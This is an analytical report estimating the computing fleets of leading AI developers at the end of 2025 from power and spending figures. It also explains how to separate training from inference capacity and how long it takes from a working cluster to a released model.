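
| Step | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed capacity | 1,900 MW | |
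| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| IT power or facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| IT overhead (equipment outside the servers) | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Computing capacity | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

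OpenAI didn't specify whether its power figure meant IT or facility power. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes IT power and partly because a facility power figure would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seems too few. In the remaining 10% of cases, the model divides the figure by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7.

OpenAI reportedly rents chips on long contracts, so older ones stay in the fleet. The model assumes that the mix of chips added each year matches what Nvidia was selling, shifted by the deployment lag. If Nvidia had sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, the 1,500-watt chip would account for 60% of that year's new megawatts in the model.

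The lag matters because Nvidia began selling Blackwell GPUs only around the end of 2024. The longer the lag, the more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were H100s and H200s, which do less computing per watt. At 1,950 MW, OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100e if it used only H100s, and 2.36 million if it used only GB200 systems. The median result lies between the two, at about 890 H100e per megawatt. Uncertainty about the lag alone could lower the result by 17% or raise it by 16%.

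The model assumes that OpenAI used practically no other company's chips. That was reasonable for 2025 but will be less so in future. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a six-year contract for 457 MW of AMD capacity, equal to almost a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

### Checking OpenAI's power against its cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. An analyst can turn spending into chips with a rental price:

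H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Annual totals understate the year-end rate when spending is growing. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, it was running at about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. From its own version of this calculation, Epoch AI gets a median of 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), which corresponds to about $1.70 per H100e-hour:

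$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) = 1.64 million H100e

That price is slightly above the $1.30 to $1.60 in a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025. The result is only 6% below the one based on power. The two methods are not fully independent, because their agreement was one of Epoch AI's reasons for reading OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

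For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), about a third more than the 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) from the power method. Assuming the same steady growth, OpenAI was then spending about $10.2 billion a year. That would have paid for only 384,000 H100e if each cost about $3 an hour, the typical H100 price in 2023, but prices had since fallen to the low $2s. Spending may instead have jumped after the end of 2024, or the bill may have covered more than chips.

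Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI published the capacity itself, while the spending method needs more assumptions. The choice of method affects estimated growth more than estimated size. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

### Anthropic's fleet, estimated from a rival's memo

Anthropic hasn't published its power capacity. The best starting figure is from OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. To allow for error, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, with a median of 1.377 GW.

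Anthropic also uses a wider mix of chips than OpenAI. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 52% of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs made up the rest, at 977:

0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 = 861 H100e per MW

1,377 MW × 861 = 1.19 million H100e

The 90% range is 842,000 to 1.72 million. The Trainium2 share is a rough guess, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

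Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. The same share of OpenAI's capacity would be about 730,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's range. However, the memo is likely biased toward understating Anthropic's capacity, because OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small.

Anthropic's later share prospectus helps explain the conflict, which may have arisen because spending rose late in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a second-hand account of leaked drafts, gives $7.3 billion for the whole year. If both figures are right, Anthropic spent more than twice as much in the second half as in the first, compared with about 1.6 times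 as much under steady growth at the reported yearly rate.

Anthropic may also have paid less per chip. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. That leaves $3.35 billion for the first quarter, or about $13.4 billion a year. Spending was still rising, so the rate at the end of 2025 was presumably lower, and 1.19 million H100e would have cost Anthropic less than $1.29 an hour each. That price is plausible for a fleet with so many cheap Trainium2 chips, so the spending figures don't rule out the memo's 1.4 GW.

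Epoch AI has no power figure for the end of 2024, so it estimates Anthropic's fleet at 209,000 H100e from spending alone. Comparing this with 1.19 million a year later suggests that the fleet grew 5.7-fold, but part of the increase could come from the change in method.

### Project Rainier

Site estimates give a minimum size for Anthropic's fleet. Project Rainier is Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with data centers of Trainium chips, and its main campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the campus's only or main user. If so, the campus's 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 would be about 40% of Anthropic's estimated fleet.

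Amazon's site in Mississippi had about another 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst attributes it to Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is likely the only user there, though this is less certain. Together the two sites suggest 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium capacity. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is a reasonable estimate.

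The same approach would have failed for OpenAI. Stargate Abilene had at most two finished buildings at the end of 2025, with about 206 MW, or 11% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed.

### Laboratories inside Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that their parent companies own, so the problem is to divide a known fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 69% of it was operating, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief said that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

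0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46%

3.42 million × 0.46 = about 1.6 million H100e

Epoch AI says the two DeepMind shares involve "significant guesswork", and the 90% range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI assigns about half of Meta's operating fleet to the company's AI laboratory. Meta uses the rest to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but it has never published how it splits its chips.

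### The developers' share of the world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
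| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (then xAI) together had about 3.5 million H100e, which is 22% of the world's operating capacity if chips take one quarter to deploy and 30% if they take two. Adding Google and Meta brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38% with a one-quarter lag. With a two-quarter lag, the five developers' share would be about half, but the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall because they depend on the same lag.

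So most of the world's AI chips were probably not serving the five leading AI developers. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but suggests that the rest served smaller developers of language models, companies running openly available models, and systems for recommendations, video, biology and robotics. An analyst who assumed that every large new site serves one of the five would overestimate their capacity.

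### Newer evidence

Epoch AI had not updated these estimates by late November 2026, but the leading developers' share has probably grown. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

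In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, they would together have 10 to 12 million H100e, or about 30% of the 36 million that companies may have sold by the end of September. Their share a year earlier was about 18%. The forecasts and the world total are both rough, so the 30% share is too.

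Spending has become a less reliable guide to capacity. Anthropic is spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year, which would pay for 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price that fits OpenAI's 2025 bill. It would pay for only 1 million at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, the price implied by Google's deal with SpaceX. Anthropic's average price must be below $4.50, because New Carlisle and Colossus 1 alone had about 1.1 million H100e at the end of November.

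Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle which capacity the company uses, because it gives neither gigawatts nor the share of each type of chip. It shows that spending will keep rising, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, fall due in the 12 months after September 2026.

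Future sites may be harder to match to a developer because permits for leased sites may list only the landlord. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease computing capacity while partners provide the land, power and day-to-day operation. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company.

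## Telling training capacity from inference capacity

Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would not show how large a model it is training, because the chips also serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, but a single training run may have used only a small part of that capacity.

### Why the same chips do both jobs

An operator can switch a server between training and inference by loading different software, because both are mostly matrix multiplication. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During inference, when the model answers a question, the chips convert the text into numbers and multiply these by the parameters in one layer of the model after another. Training begins with the same multiplications. The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter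 should change to improve the result, and adjust it.

Anthropic's share prospectus calls its computing "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how the company divides it, according to Tom's Hardware. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), which covers the amended prospectus of 2 November, reports that the company assigns this capacity where it is most productive. The same chips could therefore serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the evening.

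Satellite images can't show whether a data center is used for training or inference, because owners size the cooling, generators and substation for the chips' peak load in either case. Changes in power use over time would be more informative. Inference demand tends to follow users' working day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips in step, so their power use can rise and fall together. Outsiders rarely see such data, and the utility's reports on Meta's Hyperion site will stay confidential. An operator can also fill quiet hours with experiments, which hides the daily pattern.

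### How many chips a training run needs

The size of a training run depends on four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain over the whole run. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down.

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and assume 90 days at 35% utilization. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so each H100e contributes:

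1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 = 5.39 × 10²¹ operations

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 5.39 × 10²¹ = about 93,000 H100e

The answer varies sixfold across plausible run lengths and utilizations:

| Utilization | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 195,000 H100e | 130,000 H100e | 65,000 H100e |
| 35% | 139,000 H100e | 93,000 H100e | 46,000 H100e |
| 50% | 97,000 H100e | 65,000 H100e | 32,000 H100e |

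How many chips a run needs also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed, so the example run would need about 186,000 H100e if it used 16-bit numbers throughout. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) counts 16-bit operations and calculates that 100,000 H100s could do 3 × 10²⁶ of them in four months, which implies a utilization of a little under 30%.

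The example run would use 93,000 H100e, about 5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The whole fleet could do 9.4 × 10²⁷ operations over the same 90 days at the same utilization, 19 times as many as the example run. Fleet size therefore sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a run.

### Clues about a site's use

Site size is the most common clue. Training on one large site avoids sending data over long distances, so a very large cluster suggests plans for a large run. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI computing capacity, and said it would train frontier models there. Epoch AI points out that the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Assuming that the run used the whole cluster would have overestimated its size about threefold.

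A small site may be a training site. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s it used through Oracle. At 1,453 watts per chip, those clusters would need only about 23 and 29 MW. The minimum power for a large training run has risen since then, but not as far as gigawatt projects suggest. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 77 MW of GPUs in GB200 systems.

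Chip type is stronger evidence when the chip is unusual. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates, so inference speed depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. Dean lists the WSE-3, a wafer-sized chip from Cerebras that reads its memory almost 6,000 times as fast as an H100 but has only about half as much memory. A large order of such chips suggests inference capacity. But most AI chips are general-purpose, and owners can give older training chips to customers when newer ones arrive.

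Networking equipment can also help distinguish training from inference capacity. A large training run spreads one model over tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a cluster with few fast links between racks would be poorly suited to it. Inference can use many separate copies of a model, and each copy may fit in one rack. Dean calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, would take up 5 terabytes. That would fit in the memory of 18 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, leaving most of a 72-GPU rack for users' requests. Extensive links between racks are weaker evidence, because an owner may install them so that the cluster can be used for either purpose. Links are also hard to track from public evidence, because the switches are indoors and suppliers such as Broadcom report networking revenue for all customers together.

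A data center's distance from users is weak evidence of whether it is used for training or inference. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so a data center 1,000 km away adds about 5 milliseconds in each direction. A chatbot can take several seconds to write an answer, so few users would notice the delay. Distance matters more for choosing advertisements while a web page loads, a different kind of inference from running a chatbot.

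Company statements are most useful after a training run has finished, as when DeepSeek gave the number of chips that trained V3. Statements about a cluster's purpose can go out of date. SpaceX advertised Colossus 2 as a training cluster, and Anthropic now rents part of it. Job notices are also weak evidence. A technician who replaces servers does the same work whatever the chips compute, and engineers who run training jobs or serve models may work far from the site. A series of notices could show what a company wants to expand, but not how it divides the chips in one building between training and inference.

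### How developers divide their computing

Financial figures are better evidence than anything visible at a site, but they cover whole companies. The best-studied case is OpenAI's 2024 spending. Epoch AI cites press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion, spread over several years, for research compute. It estimates all research and development (R&D) compute at about $5 billion, which is also what remains of OpenAI's reported $6.8 billion cloud bill after subtracting inference.

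By the same estimate, only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, which is about 10% of R&D compute and 7% of all compute. The rest paid for experiments at different scales, synthetic data (text that models write for training other models), basic research and other work. The estimate excludes "derisking runs", which are trial runs that prepare for a final run. It also counts only models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, so the 10% would not include a large run that led to no release.

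Dean guessed in April 2025 that 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to training runs, which seems to contradict the 7%. Different definitions could explain much of the gap, because Dean includes attempts to scale up to the next generation and the later stages of training. But the two runs he describes, four months and two and a half months on 100,000 H100s, would use only about half of his 40%. He calls this part of his forecast exploratory.

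Later figures separate customers from R&D but don't isolate final runs:

| Developer and period | All compute | Serving users | R&D | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | About $5 billion | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About $8.3 billion | About $8 billion | About 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | At most $1.14 billion | At least $1.20 billion | At least 51% |
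| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At most $3.02 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

The R&D figure for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI, which converts it into about 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. If final runs still took 10% of that, they would have used 90,000 H100e on average, enough for about four runs a year of the size in the example. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that other AI laboratories also spend most of their R&D compute on experiments rather than final runs. This makes the 10% share more useful as a rough guide but doesn't confirm it for 2025.

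Tom's Hardware calculated the Anthropic figures from the company's prospectus, and the serving column includes free access to Claude. Anthropic's R&D category includes its own employees' use of Claude, which is inference, so it is a better measure of what Anthropic doesn't sell or give away than of what it spends on training.

The split between training and inference compute moved in opposite directions at the two companies, so neither company's split can be reliably used to predict the other's or the next year's. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. It could have served more customers by training less, so its split reflects a choice about scarce chips that it could reverse.

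Inference's share of spending can also differ from its share of chips. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. About $5 billion of that went on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, the company buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds supply. If most of that capacity served customers, inference would have taken a larger share of the quarter's spending than of the chips in use.

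Google is harder to assess. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that training for Google DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. Google's finance chief put the cloud business, which includes none of that training, at about half. Together, these figures would leave about 10% for search, advertising, the consumer version of Gemini and everything else Google runs internally. At least one figure is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

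Epoch AI's clue to DeepMind's R&D compute is an expense line in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet. The line came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and consisted mostly of shared AI research. If half of it paid for compute at Google's low internal cost, DeepMind would have had over 1 million H100e for R&D. Epoch AI thinks this may be too high but considers the expense line weak evidence for a figure of roughly that size.

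### Reinforcement learning

Developers used to spend most of a training run's computing on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Many now follow it with a large amount of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model generates text in every attempt, using the same computation as when it answers a customer.

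"Inference" can therefore mean a type of computation or a purpose, and the share of compute it covers can differ widely between the two. Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI used 33% of its compute to serve users, 20% to generate synthetic data, 2% for monitoring and 1% for AI models that help researchers. All of these involve running a model, so inference as a type of computation adds up to 56%. He assigned another 16% to reinforcement learning and similar steps after pre-training, some of which was also inference.

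This weakens several of the clues. A site full of chips that are good at inference may be helping to train the next model. The attempts can also run far from the main cluster because text takes up little space. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes a token, take up 40 gigabytes. A model with 2 trillion parameters, Dean's guess for OpenAI's Orion, takes up 4 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a hundred times as much. The remote site occasionally needs a fresh copy of the parameters, but it doesn't have to exchange data at every training step.

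The training formula also becomes less reliable, because generating text uses less of a chip's arithmetic speed. Dean assumes 10% utilization for serving users. At that rate, 93,000 H100e would do 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ at 35%. A developer could therefore use a very large cluster for months without setting a record for operations.

### Training over several sites

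Pre-training can also use more than one site. In the simplest method, each site trains the same model on different text. After every step, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated for each parameter, combine them and continue with identical copies. The time lost depends on the size of the model and the speed of the link:

time per exchange = size of the changes ÷ speed of the link

For 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, every site has to send 32 terabits, which takes 32 seconds over a link of 1 terabit a second. If the chips need 10 seconds to compute each step and wait during the exchange, they are idle three quarters of the time. At 100 terabits a second, the exchange takes 0.3 seconds and the chips are idle only 3% of the time. Distance matters much less, since 1,000 km adds a few milliseconds. The sites can also share their changes less often, for example every 100 steps,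 which cuts the traffic a hundredfold. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

In April 2025 Dean doubted that OpenAI could train across sites on a large scale. OpenAI rented from at least three providers, and he thought their data centers were unlikely to be connected well enough to support a larger run than a single cluster of about 100,000 H100s could. The argument is weaker for sites with a single owner, such as Microsoft's network of data centers, including the one near Atlanta. Cloud companies also link their data centers to copy data and shift customers' work, so a fast link shows only that joint training is possible.

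### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though OpenAI's power capacity more than tripled that year. The name GPT-5 had also suggested a much larger training run, because OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI.

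A forecast based on either trend would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the change. A hundredfold increase was hardly feasible anyway. Dean's figures imply about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, so the next generation would have needed 2 × 10²⁷. At 35% utilization, that is at least 370,000 H100e for 90 days, almost all of the 384,000 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. A likely reason for the smaller run is that reinforcement learning on a smaller model was a cheaper way to improve performance than pre-training a larger one.

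A developer with enough existing compute can also start a much larger training run by reassigning chips, with no new construction to warn outsiders. Epoch AI points out that construction continued while training runs grew more slowly, which left developers with more compute relative to the size of their runs. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

### Limits on one run and on the training share

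A tracker can defend an upper bound on a run at one site, as long as the run length and utilization are explicit. For 90 days at 35%, the estimates for 30 November 2026 give:

| Site | Computing capacity (H100e) | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 7.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |

A run of 180 days at 50% utilization could be almost three times as large. But several companies use Colossus 2, so probably none of them can use every chip there. A developer with several sites would have a higher limit if it trained across them. If OpenAI could combine Abilene with Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, which it is likely to use, it would have 75% more capacity than at Abilene alone.

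For the training share, the evidence supports a range of roughly 50 to 75% of a developer's compute for R&D of all kinds, including experiments and some inference. The share for final runs is much smaller, about 7% in the one year and company with an estimate. Because a run lasts only part of the year, its share of the fleet while it is under way can be higher:

share of fleet during the run = yearly share × 365 ÷ length of the run in days

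If a single 90-day run took the whole 7%, it would occupy 28% of the fleet. For a developer with 1 million H100e, that is 280,000 H100e and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If four such runs shared the 7% equally, each would have about 70,000 H100e and perform less than 4 × 10²⁶ operations. A run using the entire fleet could perform 5.4 × 10²⁷, about 14 times as many as each of those four.

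## The time from a working cluster to a released model

A cluster's size limits how large a training run can be, but the public sees the resulting model only after months of training and testing. The release lag is the time from a cluster coming online to the public release of a model trained on it. It begins when the deployment lag ends. For four models whose developers named the training site, the release lag was between 120 and 253 days.

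### The stages

| Stage | Rough length | Public evidence of its dates |
|---|---|---|
| Installation and testing | About 5 months from finished roof to first operation, then up to several weeks to reach full size | Satellite images, rack deliveries, company posts |
| Experiments | 0 to 2 months on the new cluster | Almost none |
| Pre-training | 2 to 4 months | Developers' statements, reported chip-hours |
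| Later training | 1 to 5 months | Developers' statements, gaps between releases |
| Safety testing | A few weeks to 7 months, overlapping with later training | Safety reports, announcements of test results |
| Release | One day to several weeks | Product announcements |

When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that installation and testing take 150 days from the time a building's roof is finished to the time it starts operating. The lag between a working cluster and a released model starts after that, but the first racks usually run before the cluster is complete. At Colossus 1, Epoch AI counts 25,000 H100e on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. At Abilene, OpenAI reported early training and inference in July 2025, two months before Epoch AI's opening date for Building 1.

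**Experiments.** Developers test a training method at small scale before they commit a whole cluster to it. These trials leave few public traces, so their length must be estimated from the dates around them. Elon Musk posted on 3 January 2025 that xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3, which was 123 days after Colossus 1 reached 100,000 chips. If pre-training took at least two months, xAI had at most about two months for experiments on the full cluster. A developer can also experiment on older chips while builders finish the new site, in which case this stage adds nothing to the lag.

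DeepSeek's pre-training run for V3 took about 57 days, and Dean puts GPT-4's at three months in mid-2022. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without naming a source. The article's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion doesn't support that length, because it is just those days multiplied by 100,000 GPUs and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

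Later training and safety testing are hard to separate, because developers test a model while they are still adjusting it. xAI released Grok 3 45 days after pre-training ended. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later.

**Release.** Models may be released in stages. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, while developers had to wait for extra security measures. The lags below end on the first day any outside customers had access.

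Adding up the stages would overestimate the lag because several of them overlap.

### Dated cases

The opening dates below are Epoch AI's estimates. "Stated" means that the developer has said it trained the model at the site.

| Cluster | Opening date | Model | Release | Lag (days) | Link between site and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 100,000 GPUs | 2 September 2024 | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 168 | Stated |
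| Colossus 1, 200,000 GPUs | 17 February 2025 | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 142 | Stated |
| Stargate Abilene, two buildings | 24 December 2025 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 120 | Stated |
| Stargate Abilene, two buildings | 24 December 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 253 | Stated; number of buildings inferred |
| Stargate Abilene, one building | 26 September 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 128–155 | Inferred from the type of chip |
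| New Carlisle (Project Rainier) | 23 June 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 154 | Inferred from the main user |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 19 October 2025 | Unknown | | | Too weak to calculate a lag |

**Colossus 1.** When xAI launched Grok 3, it said it had trained the model on Colossus. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI tried to work with Oracle's cloud for Grok 3, then bought its own chips to train and deploy the model sooner.

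xAI said it used its 200,000-GPU cluster to train Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on top of Grok 3. Epoch AI dates the expansion to 200,000 GPUs to the day xAI presented Grok 3. That date may come from the presentation, so the chips could have been running earlier and the true lag to Grok 4's release could be longer than 142 days.

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia GB200 systems at Abilene. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* (March 2026) describes two buildings in operation there, which fits Epoch AI's timeline. GPT-5.5 therefore had at most about 100,000 of the site's GPUs. The same article reports that extreme winter weather disabled liquid cooling equipment for several days, so an outage may account for part of the 120 days.

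OpenAI's statement doesn't specify which stages of development took place at Abilene. The company could have pre-trained GPT-5.5 elsewhere and used Abilene only for reinforcement learning, as xAI did with Grok 4's cluster. The 120 days would then cover only the later stages.

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, which would be 7.2 million GPUs, but it also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said GPUs.

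Two buildings with 700 full racks each hold 100,800 GPUs in total, which matches "more than 100,000". But four buildings were operating by late May, and OpenAI could have used part of each. The run probably began before then, because Buildings 3 and 4 opened only 103 days before Astra's release, and OpenAI was already reporting test results 27 days before the release. That leaves 76 days, less than the 90 that Infobae gives as the minimum.

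Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 March 2026 that the company was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" what he hoped would be the world's best model. GPT-5.5 fits this better than GPT-6 does, since it came out 42 days later and OpenAI then named Abilene as its training site. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page about OpenAI's plans, takes the model to be GPT-6. If Altman did mean Astra, the run was still going in March and the model was in testing by August, so the run would have lasted at least 148 days, unless OpenAI paused it or finished it well before the tests.

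GPT-5.3-Codex is a weaker case because Nvidia states that OpenAI trained it entirely on GB200 systems but doesn't say where. Abilene had GB200s at the time, but so did other data centers. Nvidia also describes helping OpenAI start up the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks, which then completed several large training runs. That cluster could be the first two buildings at Abilene, but Nvidia doesn't name the site.

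**Project Rainier.** Amazon says Project Rainier is for building and running Claude but doesn't tie its main campus to a particular version, so any Claude model released more than a few months after June 2025 is a candidate for measuring the lag. Using Claude Opus 4.5 gives a lag of 154 days, while using Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives more than seven months. Because the second lag is about 50% longer than the first, these figures shouldn't be used to calculate an average.

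**Colossus 2.** The News names Grok 4 as the main model that Colossus 2 was meant to train. Grok 4 can't be the site's first release, because it came out three months before the first cluster there was working. xAI had both sites until Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May 2026, so it could have trained a later Grok model at either one or both.

### How much the lag varies

The four stated cases have a median lag of 155 days and a mean of 171 days. The longest is about twice the shortest. Four cases from two companies are far too few to estimate a distribution, and two of the models share a site, Abilene.

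A difference of 133 days between the shortest and longest lag is substantial at the rate at which training compute has been growing:

5^(133 ÷ 365) = 1.8

Epoch AI's estimates of a site's size, measured in power, usually have a margin of error of a factor of 1.4. The timing of a record model is more uncertain than that, even when the cluster's opening date is known.

The result also depends on which opening date counts. The table uses the latest phase that the developer probably needed for the model. Counting from the first complete phase at each site gives longer lags:

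| Model | From the phase in the table | From the first complete phase at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 168 days | 168 days |
| Grok 4 | 142 days | 310 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 days | 209 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 253 days | 342 days |
| Median | 155 days | 260 days |

The measured lag depends on which date is chosen for the "first complete phase". Grok 3's lag would be 210 days counting from 22 July 2024, when Musk announced the start of training at Colossus 1, or 190 days counting from 11 August, when Epoch AI estimates the site had 25,000 H100 equivalents.

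### Why a lag can be misleading

Developers can start training before a site is complete. Epoch AI believes that, with engineering effort, a developer can add new chips in the middle of a training run. A run could then start in one building and finish across three, so there would be no single correct opening date to measure from.

According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on both GB200 systems and older Hopper chips. The two types of chip were probably in different clusters that opened many months apart. Measuring the lag from the newer cluster's opening would make it seem short, even though the model may have used that cluster only at the end of training.

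A company short of capacity may use a new cluster to serve users first and start training on it later. The time from working cluster to released model would then include months when the cluster was not used for training.

A developer can train new models on a cluster for years, so the useful lag for forecasts is the time until the first model that takes advantage of the new capacity. Anthropic, for example, began using Colossus 1 in May 2026, 20 months after the cluster reached 100,000 chips. If Anthropic trained a Claude model there, the lag would be at least 20 months, but that would reflect a change of tenant.

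### Using the lag in a forecast

A forecaster starts with the opening date of a cluster large enough for the run in question and adds the lag:

expected release = opening date + release lag

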